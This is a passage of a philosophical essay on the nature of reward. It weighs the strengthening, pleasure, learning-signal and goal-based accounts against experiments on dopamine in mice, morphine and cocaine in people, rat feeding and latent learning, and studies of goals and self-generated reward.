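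To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice increasingly chose the side opposite the stimulation. They showed no such bias on the stimulated trials themselves, so the light wasn't simply pushing them to one side. The stimulation strengthened their behaviour, but they gave no sign of liking it, since they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it.

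This is the best laboratory candidate for strengthening without reward. A strengthening theorist can still reply that the stimulation came during the choice, not after it. Triggering dopamine when the mouse learned the outcome didn't change its choices. When mice chose freely between ports, with no sounds to guide them, stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the port paired with it, but stimulating the tail of the striatum did not. So the tail stimulation fails Skinner's test in the simplest case. The results refute the loose claim that whatever strengthens behaviour is a reward, but not the more careful claim that whatever strengthens the behaviour it follows is a reward.

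The movement signal is a harder case for the learning-signal account. It strengthens the link between hearing a sound and choosing a side, so it is a learning signal in the general sense. If a mouse's brain represents its own turn to the left, and this representation tends to produce the signal, then the account seems to imply that turning left is a reward for the mouse. If Schroeder replied that only errors in predicting reward count, he would again be using "reward" to define reward. He can't use the mathematical form of the learning to distinguish the two kinds of signal either, because 1 − P has the same form as r − V. There may be other signals of this kind. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals.

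Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model offers Schroeder a possible reply. A simulated learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it began by going left and right equally often and continued to do so. A learner with only reward prediction errors did master it, and a learner with both was faster. Schroeder can therefore identify the relevant signals as those that can teach an initially indifferent agent to favour one outcome over another. This criterion doesn't mention reward, and it excludes action prediction errors.

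In ordinary life the two kinds of learning are hard to separate. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect on the mice early in training, and had a consistent effect only once they chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. Rewards apparently established the choice, and repetition then made it a habit. The habit still reflects what was once worth doing, even though the signal that maintains it does not reflect value. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum does depend partly on whether something is good or bad, since it responds to threats such as loud noises, but different cells may carry that information.

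### Morphine that felt like placebo

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Every 100 presses of a lever briefly turned on a light, and after 3,000 presses the volunteer received an injection of morphine or a placebo. The dose stayed the same for a week, and volunteers could earn it once each weekday. They didn't keep working for the placebo. Four of the five worked for the lowest morphine dose, 3.75 milligrams, and all five worked for 7.5, 15 and 30 milligrams.

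The volunteers also reported how the injections felt. They liked the highest dose and identified it as "dope". The middle doses had inconsistent effects, and the volunteers' reports of the lowest dose did not differ from their reports of the placebo.

Tan uses this study to argue that pleasure isn't necessary for reward, adding that the volunteers had forty-five minutes to finish pressing and that subjects in a separate study rated the lowest dose as worthless. Tan also says that the volunteers wouldn't work for doses below 3.75 milligrams, and infers that merely believing they were getting morphine can't have pleased them. Lamb and colleagues gave no smaller dose of morphine, but the placebo result supports the same inference. The volunteers didn't work for the placebo, as they should have if the ritual of the injection or the hope of a good dose had been enough. Withdrawal doesn't explain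 the result either. Robinson and Berridge report in *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993) that the volunteers showed no withdrawal symptoms even after a drug that would have brought them on in a dependent person.

A defender of the pleasure account can say that the lowest dose strengthened lever pressing without being a reward. Tan asks why anyone would do such a tedious task without a reward, but this assumes that only rewards can get people to work, which is the point in dispute. Schroeder's side can say that the dose was a reward because it produced a learning signal, even though the usual pleasure was missing. Lamb and colleagues measured only lever presses and the volunteers' reports, neither of which is a learning signal, so both sides can accept their finding that a drug can keep people working without any pleasure they report. There were also only five volunteers, and some may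 have felt a slight pleasure that the questionnaires were too coarse to detect.

Lamb and colleagues concluded that the reinforcing effects of morphine don't seem to be causally related to liking it, but their results don't support this for the higher doses. People may work for a small dose they don't enjoy and still work for a large one partly because they enjoy it.

Robinson and Berridge report that Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin found something similar with cocaine. Users reliably chose 4 milligrams over a placebo, though the dose had no effect on their reported feelings or their heart and circulation. They often insisted that both options were placebo and that they were sampling them equally. Pober reports Schroeder as saying that nobody can fail to notice receiving a reward. If so, the cocaine wasn't a reward for these users, even though it governed their choices. Schroeder would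 do better to give up the claim about noticing, which his theory doesn't need.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain such cases by separating liking from wanting, by which they mean the pull of incentive salience. They think repeated drug use sensitizes the brain system behind wanting, while liking stays the same or declines. Whether this explains the morphine result depends on whether opioids act on that system in people. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. Two studies of long-term heroin users on methadone found no dopamine release after an opioid. A third gave morphine to people who had used opioids but weren't dependent on them, and found a change of 8–9% in a brain-scan measure of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge argue that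 this could reflect a fivefold rise in dopamine, because the measure is insensitive. Critics they quote add that the change was smaller in people who reported more of a high. We would expect this if dopamine and pleasure are separate, but it doesn't show that 3.75 milligrams released any dopamine in Lamb's volunteers.

### Eating more without liking it more

The second study that Tan relies on concerns electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which makes rats eat. Some researchers had suggested that it did so by making food taste better. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by watching the rats' faces.

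*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) explains the method, in which an experimenter puts a drop of liquid straight into a rat's mouth so that the rat doesn't have to seek or choose it. Sugar usually makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape and rub their chins. Human infants and several other mammals react to tastes in similar ways. Reactions to the same taste can also change. Hungry rats react more positively to sugar than full ones, and rats that have felt sick after something sweet will gape at it. Still, the reactions are only indirect evidence of feeling, since the brainstem can produce basic versions of them without the rest of the brain.

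Under stimulation, the rats ate more than four times as much food, but they showed no more positive reactions to sugar. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust. Tan concludes that the rats viewed the food as rewarding but got no pleasure from it. That conclusion is too strong, because Berridge and Valenstein found only that stimulation didn't increase the positive reactions. The rats may have enjoyed sugar about as much as they normally did. If so, the food was still a reward on the pleasure account, and the stimulation made the rats pursue it more without making it more of a reward.

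The eating alone also isn't evidence that the current strengthens behaviour, because a rat that eats more while the current is on need not be more disposed to repeat what it did before the food came. But an earlier paper, *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), reports that every animal that ate when researchers stimulated this region would also work at a high rate to stimulate itself. So the current can strengthen behaviour. A defender of the pleasure account can say that the current strengthens behaviour without being a reward, and Schroeder's side can say that it is a reward without pleasure. Both replies assume that the current isn't pleasant, but the test with sugar shows only whether it makes food taste better. The current might be pleasant in some other way, as a warm bath is.

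### One event, three effects

The psychologist Norman White and his colleagues found a sharper conflict in rats that ran down an alley to food paired with morphine. According to Robinson and Berridge, the rats ran faster and faster but also learned to avoid food paired with the drug. White suggested that morphine acts directly on a brain mechanism of reinforcement, regardless of how the animal feels about the drug.

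White distinguishes three processes that a single event can set off. The first is reward, which he defines as a pleasant state that draws an animal towards whatever produced it. The second is the strengthening of a response, which makes a situation more likely to trigger the act the animal performed there. The third is the strengthening of memory, which helps the animal retain what it has just learned. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, report the first part of this scheme, noting that White uses "reinforcement" only for strengthened responses and "reward" only for the power to make animals approach.

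Strengthening a memory can have the opposite effect to strengthening a response. Suppose a rat steps off a platform, gets a shock, and then receives food. If the food strengthened the response, the rat would step off more readily next time, but if it strengthened the memory of the shock, the rat would stay on the platform. In the second case, a theorist who looked only at the behaviour might conclude that the food was a punishment.

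Food usually triggers all three processes, which may be why people equate reward and reinforcement. On White's scheme, strengthening theorists use the word "reward" for reinforcement, which is a different effect of food. They can answer that experiments show there are three processes but not which of them deserves the word "reward". That is true, but they must then explain why the word belongs to the process that made White's rats run faster, even though the same rats avoided what they were running towards.

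### The case for pleasure

The pleasure account describes those rats naturally. The drug strengthened running, but it was not a reward because they didn't enjoy it. The account also implies, as expected, that the stimulation was not a reward for Greenstreet's mice, which showed no liking for it. On this account, a fully expected smile can be a reward, and so can the steak given to a dog that can no longer learn.

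Some animals seem to enjoy things they will do nothing to get. For example, the rats that still enjoy sugar without dopamine will starve with food in front of them. Berridge and Robinson found that such rats could also learn to dislike a taste paired with illness. Castro and colleagues describe rats with damage to the central amygdala. When these rats were short of salt, they showed signs of enjoying a very salty liquid, but they neither sought it nor swallowed more of it when it was in their mouths. On the pleasure account, the sugar and the salt were rewards for these animals, and the damage had cut the link between reward and action. This view is reasonable, but it makes reward much less useful for predicting what an animal will do.

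Unfelt morphine is the hardest case for the pleasure account if pleasure has to be conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that it does. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he treats pleasure as a representation of adaptive value, which is roughly how good something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. The person need not think of it in those terms. To them, pleasure is simply a quality that comes in degrees, and it influences their decisions and teaches them what to value. His example of unconscious pleasure is the signal that the gut sends to the brain when it detects sugar or fat. A small dose of morphine might likewise have pleased Lamb's volunteers without their being aware of it. Some support for this comes from Castro and colleagues, who report that a drug that stimulates mu opioid receptors, as morphine does, makes rats react more positively to sugar if the drug reaches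 the right part of the brain.

Carruthers also uses pleasure to explain why people work for rewards they haven't yet received. He thinks that when someone imagines seeing the ocean, the brain responds to the image with some immediate pleasure, which becomes part of the desire to go. He therefore explains desire by pleasure, whereas many philosophers explain pleasure by desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting the enjoyment to continue or wanting another such task. If he is right, the pleasure account doesn't reduce to the view that rewards are whatever people want.

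If pleasure can be unconscious, it becomes hard to distinguish from a learning signal. Much of the appeal of the pleasure account is the idea that a reward feels good to someone. Schroeder would readily say that a gut signal that changes a person's choices without ever being felt produces reward without pleasure. Carruthers can reply that his signals represent value and so can be wrong about it, whereas Schroeder's only have to produce learning. This is a real difference between the theories, but how often Lamb's volunteers pressed the lever is not evidence for one over the other.

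### Evidence that could decide

Researchers could look for pleasure in ways that don't rely on reports or work. If a dose of morphine too small to feel made a rat react more positively to sugar, that would support the idea of unconscious pleasure. Researchers could also repeat Kamin's blocking experiment with the unfelt dose as the outcome, to test whether it drives learning as the prediction-error theory describes. If the animal learned nothing about the added light, the dose would probably be working through a prediction error, much as food does. If the animal learned about the light as readily as usual, Schroeder's side would have less reason to class the dose with ordinary rewards.

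Another approach is to test the dose against other things a person values. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let five men who used opioids work for morphine or for money. As the dose rose, they worked more for the drug and less for the money. When the researchers doubled the pay from $1 to $2 for each completed set of presses, the men worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them pressing, but not for the highest. So a person can value a small dose of morphine but value a larger payment more. The experiment would bear on the dispute only if it used a dose that the men couldn't tell from placebo. If they still gave up some pay for that dose, it would be acting much like an ordinary reward, but if they kept pressing at the same rate whatever the alternative paid, the pressing would look more like a habit.

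None of these results forces anyone to change a definition. A defender of the pleasure account could accept that unfelt morphine resembles food in every respect except pleasure and still refuse to call it a reward, but this would separate things that scientists have good reason to study together. The stimulation that Greenstreet and colleagues used is different, because it strengthened choices in the sound task without drawing the mice to a place or a port. Calling it a reward would lead people to expect behaviour that didn't occur. The evidence on unfelt morphine is more limited, but people chose small doses of cocaine over placebo without feeling anything, so these drugs look more like food than like mere repetition.

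### Radioman with a learning signal

Warren Quinn's Radioman turns on radios without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. As it stands, the story isn't a counterexample to the strengthening account, because Quinn gives Radioman a disposition to act but doesn't say that anything strengthens it. Radioman might have been born with the disposition or acquired it from a blow to the head. The story isn't a counterexample to the learning-signal account either. As Pober explains, Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that Radioman wants radios to be on, because on their theory a disposition to act is not enough for desire.

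In a variant of the story, turning on a radio also triggers a positive learning signal in Radioman's brain. The signal makes him even more likely to turn on the next radio, but he still gets no pleasure from doing so and sees no value in it. On the strengthening account, the radio's coming on is now a reward for him, because it strengthens the act it follows.

Whether the learning-signal account implies that there is a reward depends on what triggers the signal. If an electrode triggers it whenever Radioman's hand touches a switch, nothing he represents has produced the signal, so the account doesn't imply a reward. If the sound of the radio produces a signal only because he associates the sound with his mother's kitchen, he may intrinsically desire something to do with her, and the radio is at most a means to it. If the signal merely registers a movement that his brain didn't predict, as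 in the mice, Schroeder can exclude it by requiring a signal that could teach him to favour one outcome over another.

But if representing a radio as on directly produces a learning signal of the right kind, then the radio's being on is a reward for Radioman, and by Arpaly and Schroeder's definition he intrinsically desires it. We could keep the ordinary judgement by requiring that he also enjoy it or see some good in it, but we would then have to give up the claim that the learning signal is what makes something a reward. Pober's revised theory also implies that Radioman would desire radios to be on once his reward system had learned to predict reward from them.

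Schroeder would probably accept the result, since he thinks it "no great innovation" to find desires that nobody had suspected. He has a fair argument for this, because such a signal would change more than how often Radioman turned a knob. If radios came on only when he pulled a cord, he would learn to pull the cord, and if they were kept in the attic, he would learn to go up there. A man who finds new ways to get radios playing looks much more like someone who wants them on than Quinn's original character did. He would still be unable to say what good he saw in having them on, and people who think that a reward must seem good to the agent in some way will take this as a reason to reject the learning-signal account.

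## Is something a reward because the agent wants it?

A man who climbs to the attic to get a radio playing seems to want it on. If he does, he might want it on because that is a reward for him, or it might be a reward for him because he wants it. The strengthening account and the pleasure account both define reward without mentioning wanting, so their supporters can use reward to explain wanting, for example by saying that a rat wants sugar because sugar has strengthened its behaviour, or pleased it, in the past. On the goal-based account, sugar is a reward for the rat because the rat wants it.

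On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, wanting something doesn't explain why it is a reward, and its being a reward doesn't explain why the agent wants it. Intrinsically desiring something is the same state as constituting it as a reward, and a state can't explain itself. They can agree that the radio's being on is a reward because the man wants it on, but on their theory this only means that he constitutes it as one, and the learning signal explains both his wanting it and its being a reward. A goal-based theorist needs wanting to be more basic than reward, so must say what wanting is without mentioning rewards or learning signals.

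What caused a desire can differ from what makes something a reward now. Suppose a girl practises the piano because her father gives her sweets for it, and after a few years she loves playing. The sweets helped cause that love, but playing may now be a reward for her because she loves it. So a goal-based theorist can accept that past rewards shape most of what people want.

### Reward as progress towards a goal

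In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield reach the goal-based account through what they call the reward paradox. Researchers who train a computer program by reinforcement learning decide what earns it points, but nobody does this for animals. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, so the animal has to determine their value itself.

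Their solution extends an old theory of bodily needs. An animal's brain has setpoints, which are target levels for things like water and energy, and a reward is whatever brings the animal closer to them:

reward = old distance from the setpoints − new distance

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If we treat these shortfalls as two sides of a right-angled triangle, the animal is 5 units from its setpoints. A unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, so the water is worth 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, so the food is worth 0.53. Once the animal has drunk enough, more water is worth nothing.

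Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for things like money, health and professional standing. If a student decides to become a lawyer, passing an exam becomes a reward because it brings her closer to that goal. They cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) define reward as a signal that measures how well an agent is doing at its current goal. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for her friends and the other racing. Reaching the friends is a reward for the first skier, and a fast time is a reward for the second. This definition is more specific than Tan's positive stance because it identifies the agent's current goal as the state that makes something a reward.

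But some rewards don't seem to fulfil any goal. Juechems and Summerfield concede that people take an extra bite of dessert when they are full and linger at parties after doing their social duty. Animals also keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs. A goal-based theorist can reply that the diner wants the taste for its own sake. That reply seems fair for someone who has eaten dessert before, but a baby tasting sugar for the first time can't have had sugar as a goal.

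There is also evidence that people keep track of reward separately from their current goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. How well an option fitted the task explained people's choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. But the researchers also found separate brain signals of expected reward. Someone who succeeds in finding the worst option may still not want it. The goal-based theorist can say that this person has two goals, a brief one set by the task and a lasting one concerning the options themselves. If so, "current goal" is too narrow a phrase for what makes something a reward.

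### Working for a meaningless picture

If wanting something can make it a reward, getting people to aim for an arbitrary object should be enough to turn it into one. Molinaro and Collins tested this online with university students in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. In each block of trials, a student saw six images, such as vegetables or famous monuments, 13 or 14 times each, and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each image.

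In some blocks, a correct key press produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, students first saw two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". A correct press then produced the goal pattern without its label, and a wrong press produced the nongoal pattern. Students also had to press a separate key to "collect" each point or goal pattern, which showed whether they had recognised it.

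In the first experiment, with 90 students, the patterns changed on every trial, so no pattern had time to become associated with anything good. The students still chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% when they received points and about 33% if they had guessed. In the second experiment, with 93 students, the same two patterns were used throughout, and students chose correctly 76% of the time with patterns and 79% with points. The gap may have been smaller because students no longer had to remember a new goal on every trial. They also came to like the goal pattern more, relative to the other one, as the experiment went on, which could also explain the smaller gap. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that an instruction alone can make something a reward.

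Brain imaging gives some support for calling these patterns rewards. In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) found that goal patterns people had seen only once produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) proposed that such outcomes are a third class of reward, alongside primary rewards, such as food, and secondary rewards, such as money, which get their value by association with primary ones.

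The 2026 experiments also suggest how an instruction produces this effect. Students learned less well as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four, although they needed to remember only one at a time. They did better when a simple rule, such as "all the goal shapes are filled in", distinguished the goals from the rest. Molinaro and Collins infer that people first hold a goal in working memory, which has limited capacity, and later store a simple rule that they can apply without effort. In another experiment, students learned less well when the same pattern was sometimes the goal and sometimes not.

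A strengthening theorist can accept these results and say that the instruction gave the pattern its power to strengthen behaviour, just as thirst does for water. The goal-based theorist has an advantage because the students' aim explains where that power came from, and nothing about the pattern itself does.

It is less clear that the students wanted the patterns for their own sake, as the goal-based account requires. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that someone who follows a psychologist's instructions may attach no value to the result. They may only want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. If so, the pattern was a means, and the reward was success at the task. If the account counted means as rewards too, as Juechems and Summerfield do when they treat any progress as a reward, then every step towards a cup of coffee would be a reward.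 Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, uses making coffee to explain why theorists usually deny this. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself, but grinding the beans almost certainly isn't. It has value only because it leads to the drink.

The students might also have learned without any reward. A goal pattern indicated that they had pressed the right key. Someone who didn't care about the pattern could have remembered this, just as people can remember which switch works the hall light. Wanting to do well would then explain why the students used what they knew, but not how they learned it.

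### What a rat learns about food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik found something similar in rats in 1930. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning* describes how three groups of rats had to find their way through a complex maze with a food box at the end. One group found food there every time, one never did, and one found food only after the tenth day. When food appeared, the third group soon did as well as the first. Ormrod (2008) concludes that these rats must have learned just as much as the others during the first ten days, although their behaviour didn't show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

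Tolman proposed that reinforcement affects what animals do and not what they learn. On this view, the rats already knew the maze, and the food gave them a reason to use what they knew. Rats seem to like exploring, so they may have had a reward other than food during the first ten days. That reward doesn't explain why they took the correct path once they had found food, because exploring a blind alley should have been just as rewarding. Simply Psychology also describes rats choosing a path they had never taken, in the direction of the food. Rats that had learned only a fixed series of turns would have had no reason to choose it.

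Thorndike's idea that satisfaction stamps in the response that precedes it has trouble explaining what rats did after their first run that ended in food. On that run, a rat presumably still entered some blind alleys. If food stamped in whatever came before it, the rat should have become more inclined to enter them again, at least those near the end, but it became less inclined to. A strengthening theorist can reply that the food strengthened going to the food box, and that entering the blind alleys was only a clumsy way of getting there. This description is reasonable, but it classifies the rat's behaviour by what the rat was trying to reach. The goal-based theorist will say that the explanation then depends on the food being the rat's goal.

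None of this requires Tolman to have held a modern theory of the mind. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that philosophers and psychologists distort Tolman's 1948 article by reading it as a break with behaviourism.

Rigoli describes a 1992 study in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat until they were full and kept the others hungry. When he gave both groups the lever but withheld the food, they pressed it equally often. When pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. Rigoli explains that these rats had only ever eaten the food when hungry, so they still valued it until they ate it when full and found that it was no longer worth working for.

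The first half of this result is ambiguous. The full rats may have kept pressing because they valued the food, or because earlier training had stamped in the pressing, so that being full made no difference. A better test is to make the food less attractive while the rats are away from the lever, then see whether they press less when no food comes. Since pressing has brought no food in the meantime, any drop must come from what they now know about the food. Rigoli reports that animals press less in such tests after short training but not after long training. This agrees with the experiments on habits that Rolls describes. So stamping in fits long-practised habits fairly well, but early in training rewards seem to guide an animal as goals.

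Balleine's full rats also create a difficulty for the goal-based account. They pressed for the food, so presumably they wanted it, but they lost interest when they got it. It seems natural to say that they wanted it because they expected a reward and then found that it wasn't one, but this makes their wanting depend on a prior idea of reward. The goal-based theorist has to say that the rats never wanted the food for its own sake, but wanted something it used to provide, such as relief from hunger or a pleasant taste. This is plausible, and it resembles what Schroeder says about the hungry child and her bread roll, but it means that an animal's real goals may not include the things it works for.

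### How a neutral thing becomes a reward

Rigoli asks how something that an animal doesn't care about can come to be a reward in its own right. He represents an agent's values as a list that gives each outcome a number. For someone who likes chocolate, the chocolate in the fridge might have a value of 10 and the fridge a value of 0. Opening the fridge is useful only as a means of getting the chocolate.

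Animals will work for things that were once neutral. If a light has regularly come before food, rats will press a lever that turns on the light and gives no food. But they may want the light only as a means to the food they expect to follow it. To test this, John Parkinson and his colleagues (2005), whose study Rigoli describes, first showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick, so that the rats no longer valued the sugar water. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue. The rats pressed it, which they shouldn't have done if they had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water.

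Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. An old habit wouldn't explain the lever pressing, even though habits also survive when food loses its value, because the training had paired the cue with sugar water and hadn't involved the lever. The rats took up a new activity to get the cue, much as someone who wants radios on learns to climb to the attic.

On Rigoli's explanation, the brain stores a value for the cue that it can use without recalling what the cue used to predict. This value changes with each pairing, by the same rule as Juan's expectation of a smile, and it leads the animal to treat the cue as an end. Other experiments suggest that cues vary in how much their value depends on what they used to predict. In a study by Robert Rescorla, a visual cue signalled food, and a tone later signalled the visual cue. When the food lost its value, animals stopped reacting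 to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone, which had never come with food. The study measured automatic reactions to signals, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would also work to hear the tone.

Acquired rewards are also less durable than Parkinson's result may suggest. If a cue keeps appearing without food, animals eventually stop working for it. This counts against the claim that they want the cue for its own sake, since someone who loves the piano doesn't need occasional sweets to keep playing. But the animals may want the cue for its own sake and still need occasional food to keep wanting it. Rigoli notes that a learned reaction that has died out in one place can return in another, which suggests that the animal hasn't lost what it learned. It is unknown whether the same is true of acquired rewards.

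These results support the goal-based account by showing that an animal's ends can change, but they don't show whether wanting or reward comes first. The cue acquired its value by being paired with a reward, so there was a reward before the animal wanted the cue. The cue may now be a reward because the animal wants it, but a strengthening theorist will say it is a reward because it strengthens lever pressing. Parkinson's rats behaved as both descriptions predict.

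### The regress of goals

If new goals come from past rewards, and past rewards were rewards because of earlier goals, it is unclear how the process could have begun. De Font-Reaulx, who holds instead that reward signals are evidence of value, argues that learning means getting better at something, so if a child learns to care about fairness, doing so must be an improvement by some standard. On the goal-based account, the only standards are the child's goals, and if those were learned too, learning them must have been an improvement by some further standard.

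Juechems and Summerfield admit that their view seems circular. Reinforcement learning theorists usually say that people choose goals for the reward they expect from them, but that doesn't explain the choice if reward is just progress towards a goal. They suggest that people form some goals as means to simpler ones and take others from friends or advertising, but they say they don't know how people come to have goals, and that the process is probably partly arbitrary.

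Molinaro and Collins accept the circularity and think it may be part of how minds work. Reaching a goal produces a reward, the reward raises the stored value of having that goal, and the person becomes more likely to adopt it again. They suggest this cycle could help explain habits and compulsive drug use.

This reply works up to a point, because goals and rewards produce each other in sequence. If a man sets himself the goal of running five kilometres, finishing is a reward because he wanted to finish, and that reward may lead him to aim for ten the next week. Neither goal depends on a reward that it also creates. But each person's goals began at some point, and the reply doesn't explain where the first ones came from.

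The obvious place to stop is with goals that nobody had to learn. Rigoli counts food, water and sex among the rewards that evolution supplied, and cites evidence that very young children also seek company and new things even when they gain nothing else from them. A goal-based theorist must then decide whether a newborn wants milk before ever tasting it. If not, milk is a reward for some reason other than the newborn's wanting it, and the goal-based account is false for the earliest rewards. If the newborn does want milk, the theorist has to say what this wanting consists of. It can't be a readiness to enjoy milk or to learn from it, because then the pleasure account or the learning-signal account would explain why milk is a reward.

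Having a setpoint is not enough to make something a reward. A newborn's brain may compare its present level of nourishment with a target, and one could call this a very simple form of wanting. But a thermostat also compares a temperature with a target, and few people think that a warm room is a reward for a thermostat. The likeliest missing features are pleasure, learning and a tendency to act, which are the features that the rival accounts start from.

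Another way to stop the regress is to deny that people acquire every goal by getting better at something. Rigoli argues that people also adopt goals they see others pursuing. A boy who sees his older sister collecting stamps may start to want stamps without having judged, even unconsciously, that they would serve a goal he already had. This is possible, though he may also want her approval. Copying explains how goals spread, but it requires someone who already has goals to copy.

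Making innate rewards basic also has a problem, because it seems to turn science and love into mere means of getting food, sex and safety, as de Font-Reaulx points out. Parkinson's experiment suggests an answer, because the cue got its value from sugar water and kept it when the rats no longer wanted sugar water. Love may likewise originate in feeding and warmth without being a means to them. De Font-Reaulx separately objects to the goal-based account because a desire to prove a theorem and a need for calories play such different roles in the mind that it is odd to treat them as the same kind of thing. Parkinson's result doesn't answer this objection, since a light that rats will press a lever for is much closer to calories than to a theorem.

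### Rewarding oneself at will

If wanting something makes it a reward, an agent could apparently make anything a reward by deciding to want it. For example, a prisoner could decide to want to be in prison, and a student could decide to want to fail. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks what stops agents who choose their own rewards from entering "perpetual bliss", in which every state is as rewarding as they like. Part of his answer is that evolution would remove such agents, because animals that enjoy being eaten are unlikely to survive for long.

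People also can't want things just by deciding to. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) studies rewards that people produce for themselves, which he calls endogenous. His main example is solitaire. Winning brings no money or status and predicts no other success, yet players come to care about it, though only gradually. Suppose someone offers you a million dollars to make the next turn of a card extremely important to you, and will check your body for signs of suspense. Ainslie thinks you would fail, even with that incentive. People build up an interest by risking a little attention many times, and then they can't switch it off at will either.

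This answers the simplest form of the objection. An agent can make something a reward without deciding that it is one, just as a person's immune system can make peanuts dangerous to them without the person choosing this. But people do have some control over their interests, as the solitaire player shows, so it is still worth asking why they don't gradually train themselves to delight in everything.

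Ainslie replies that endogenous reward depends on an appetite, and that getting the reward too easily uses up this appetite. A solitaire player can win at any time by making one illegal move, and is sometimes tempted to, but players learn that the game stops mattering to them if they cheat. Repetition has a similar effect. People who tire of a game after several rounds enjoy it again after a rest, but they never fully regain their appetite for a joke they have heard many times, because they know what is coming.

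According to Ainslie, the most rewarding events are therefore rare, surprising and outside the person's control. A baseball fan gets more from a real game than from a computer simulation, and more from today's game than from an old one, even if he doesn't know how the old one ended. Ainslie thinks this is also why people make so much of their enjoyment depend on practical projects. A business's success depends on the outside world, so its owner can't easily cheat. If someone suspects they are creating obstacles just to make the work exciting, the work will matter less to them.

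Gershman reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He proposes that agents choose goals by their expected prediction error, which is the value they would really get by pursuing a goal minus the value they currently expect:

expected prediction error = real value − expected value

Suppose learning to juggle would be worth 8 to someone who expects 3 from it. The expected error is 5, so juggling is an attractive goal. Once she has learned to juggle and expects 8, the error is zero and she moves on to another goal. An agent that decided to find everything wonderful would soon expect everything to be wonderful, and its errors would also be zero. Refusing to learn could keep its errors large, but would make it worse at getting what it wanted. Gershman cites a gambling study as evidence that people care about such errors. In that study, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people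 said they were from moment to moment.

Gershman's rule is also relevant to the regress, because it gives the agent a standard for choosing goals without the agent having to choose that standard. The rule can't fully explain what people want, since they still value meals and friends that no longer surprise them. Gershman allows for this with a version in which agents care about value as well as error.

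Ainslie's evidence is mostly everyday observation and imagined cases, and he says his proposal is far less precise than theories based on outside rewards. But solitaire is a real difficulty for the view that all acquired rewards come from pairing with other rewards. People play solitaire for decades, whereas a cue that no longer comes with food gradually loses its effect on a rat. Ainslie argues that if a win got its value by predicting some other reward, it should lose that value when it stops predicting that reward.

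Ainslie uses "reward" for an internal process that selects among activities, and he regards winning at solitaire as an occasion for that process. On his theory, players take an interest in a game and keep it up because doing so is rewarding, and they drop games that stop being rewarding. The win rewards the player only because she wants it, which makes solitaire look at first like the best case for the goal-based account. But Ainslie also holds that she keeps wanting to win because wanting it has been rewarding. To accept this too, a goal-based theorist would have to find a further goal that the internal reward fulfils, and Ainslie's theory doesn't provide one.

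## Can an agent's reward signal be mistaken?

A solitaire player can be wrong about the rules or her chances. But if a win is a reward for her because she wants it, her desire can't be inaccurate about whether it is one. Similarly, the price tag on a vase sets its price in that shop, so the tag can be foolish but not inaccurate. An appraiser's estimate of what the vase would fetch at auction can be too high, because the auction price doesn't depend on the estimate.

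An agent's reward signal can be mistaken if it tracks something that doesn't depend on the agent's response, because the agent can then get the signal from something that isn't really rewarding. This kind of mistake isn't possible if the response itself makes things rewards. Agent-based theorists would be expected to hold that the response makes things rewards, but some philosophers who also start from the agent's learning system argue that it tracks something independent.

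### Received and expected reward

As Pober describes Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the reward system continuously calculates how much reward the agent is receiving and how much it can expect in the near future. The expectation can be false, as when Homer unwrapped his Milky Way bar and his brain predicted more reward than he got. But Arpaly and Schroeder think the calculation of received reward can't be false, because it sets how much reward the agent is receiving. Schroeder also holds that anything that represents the world can misrepresent it. Together, these claims imply that the signal for received reward doesn't represent an amount of reward.

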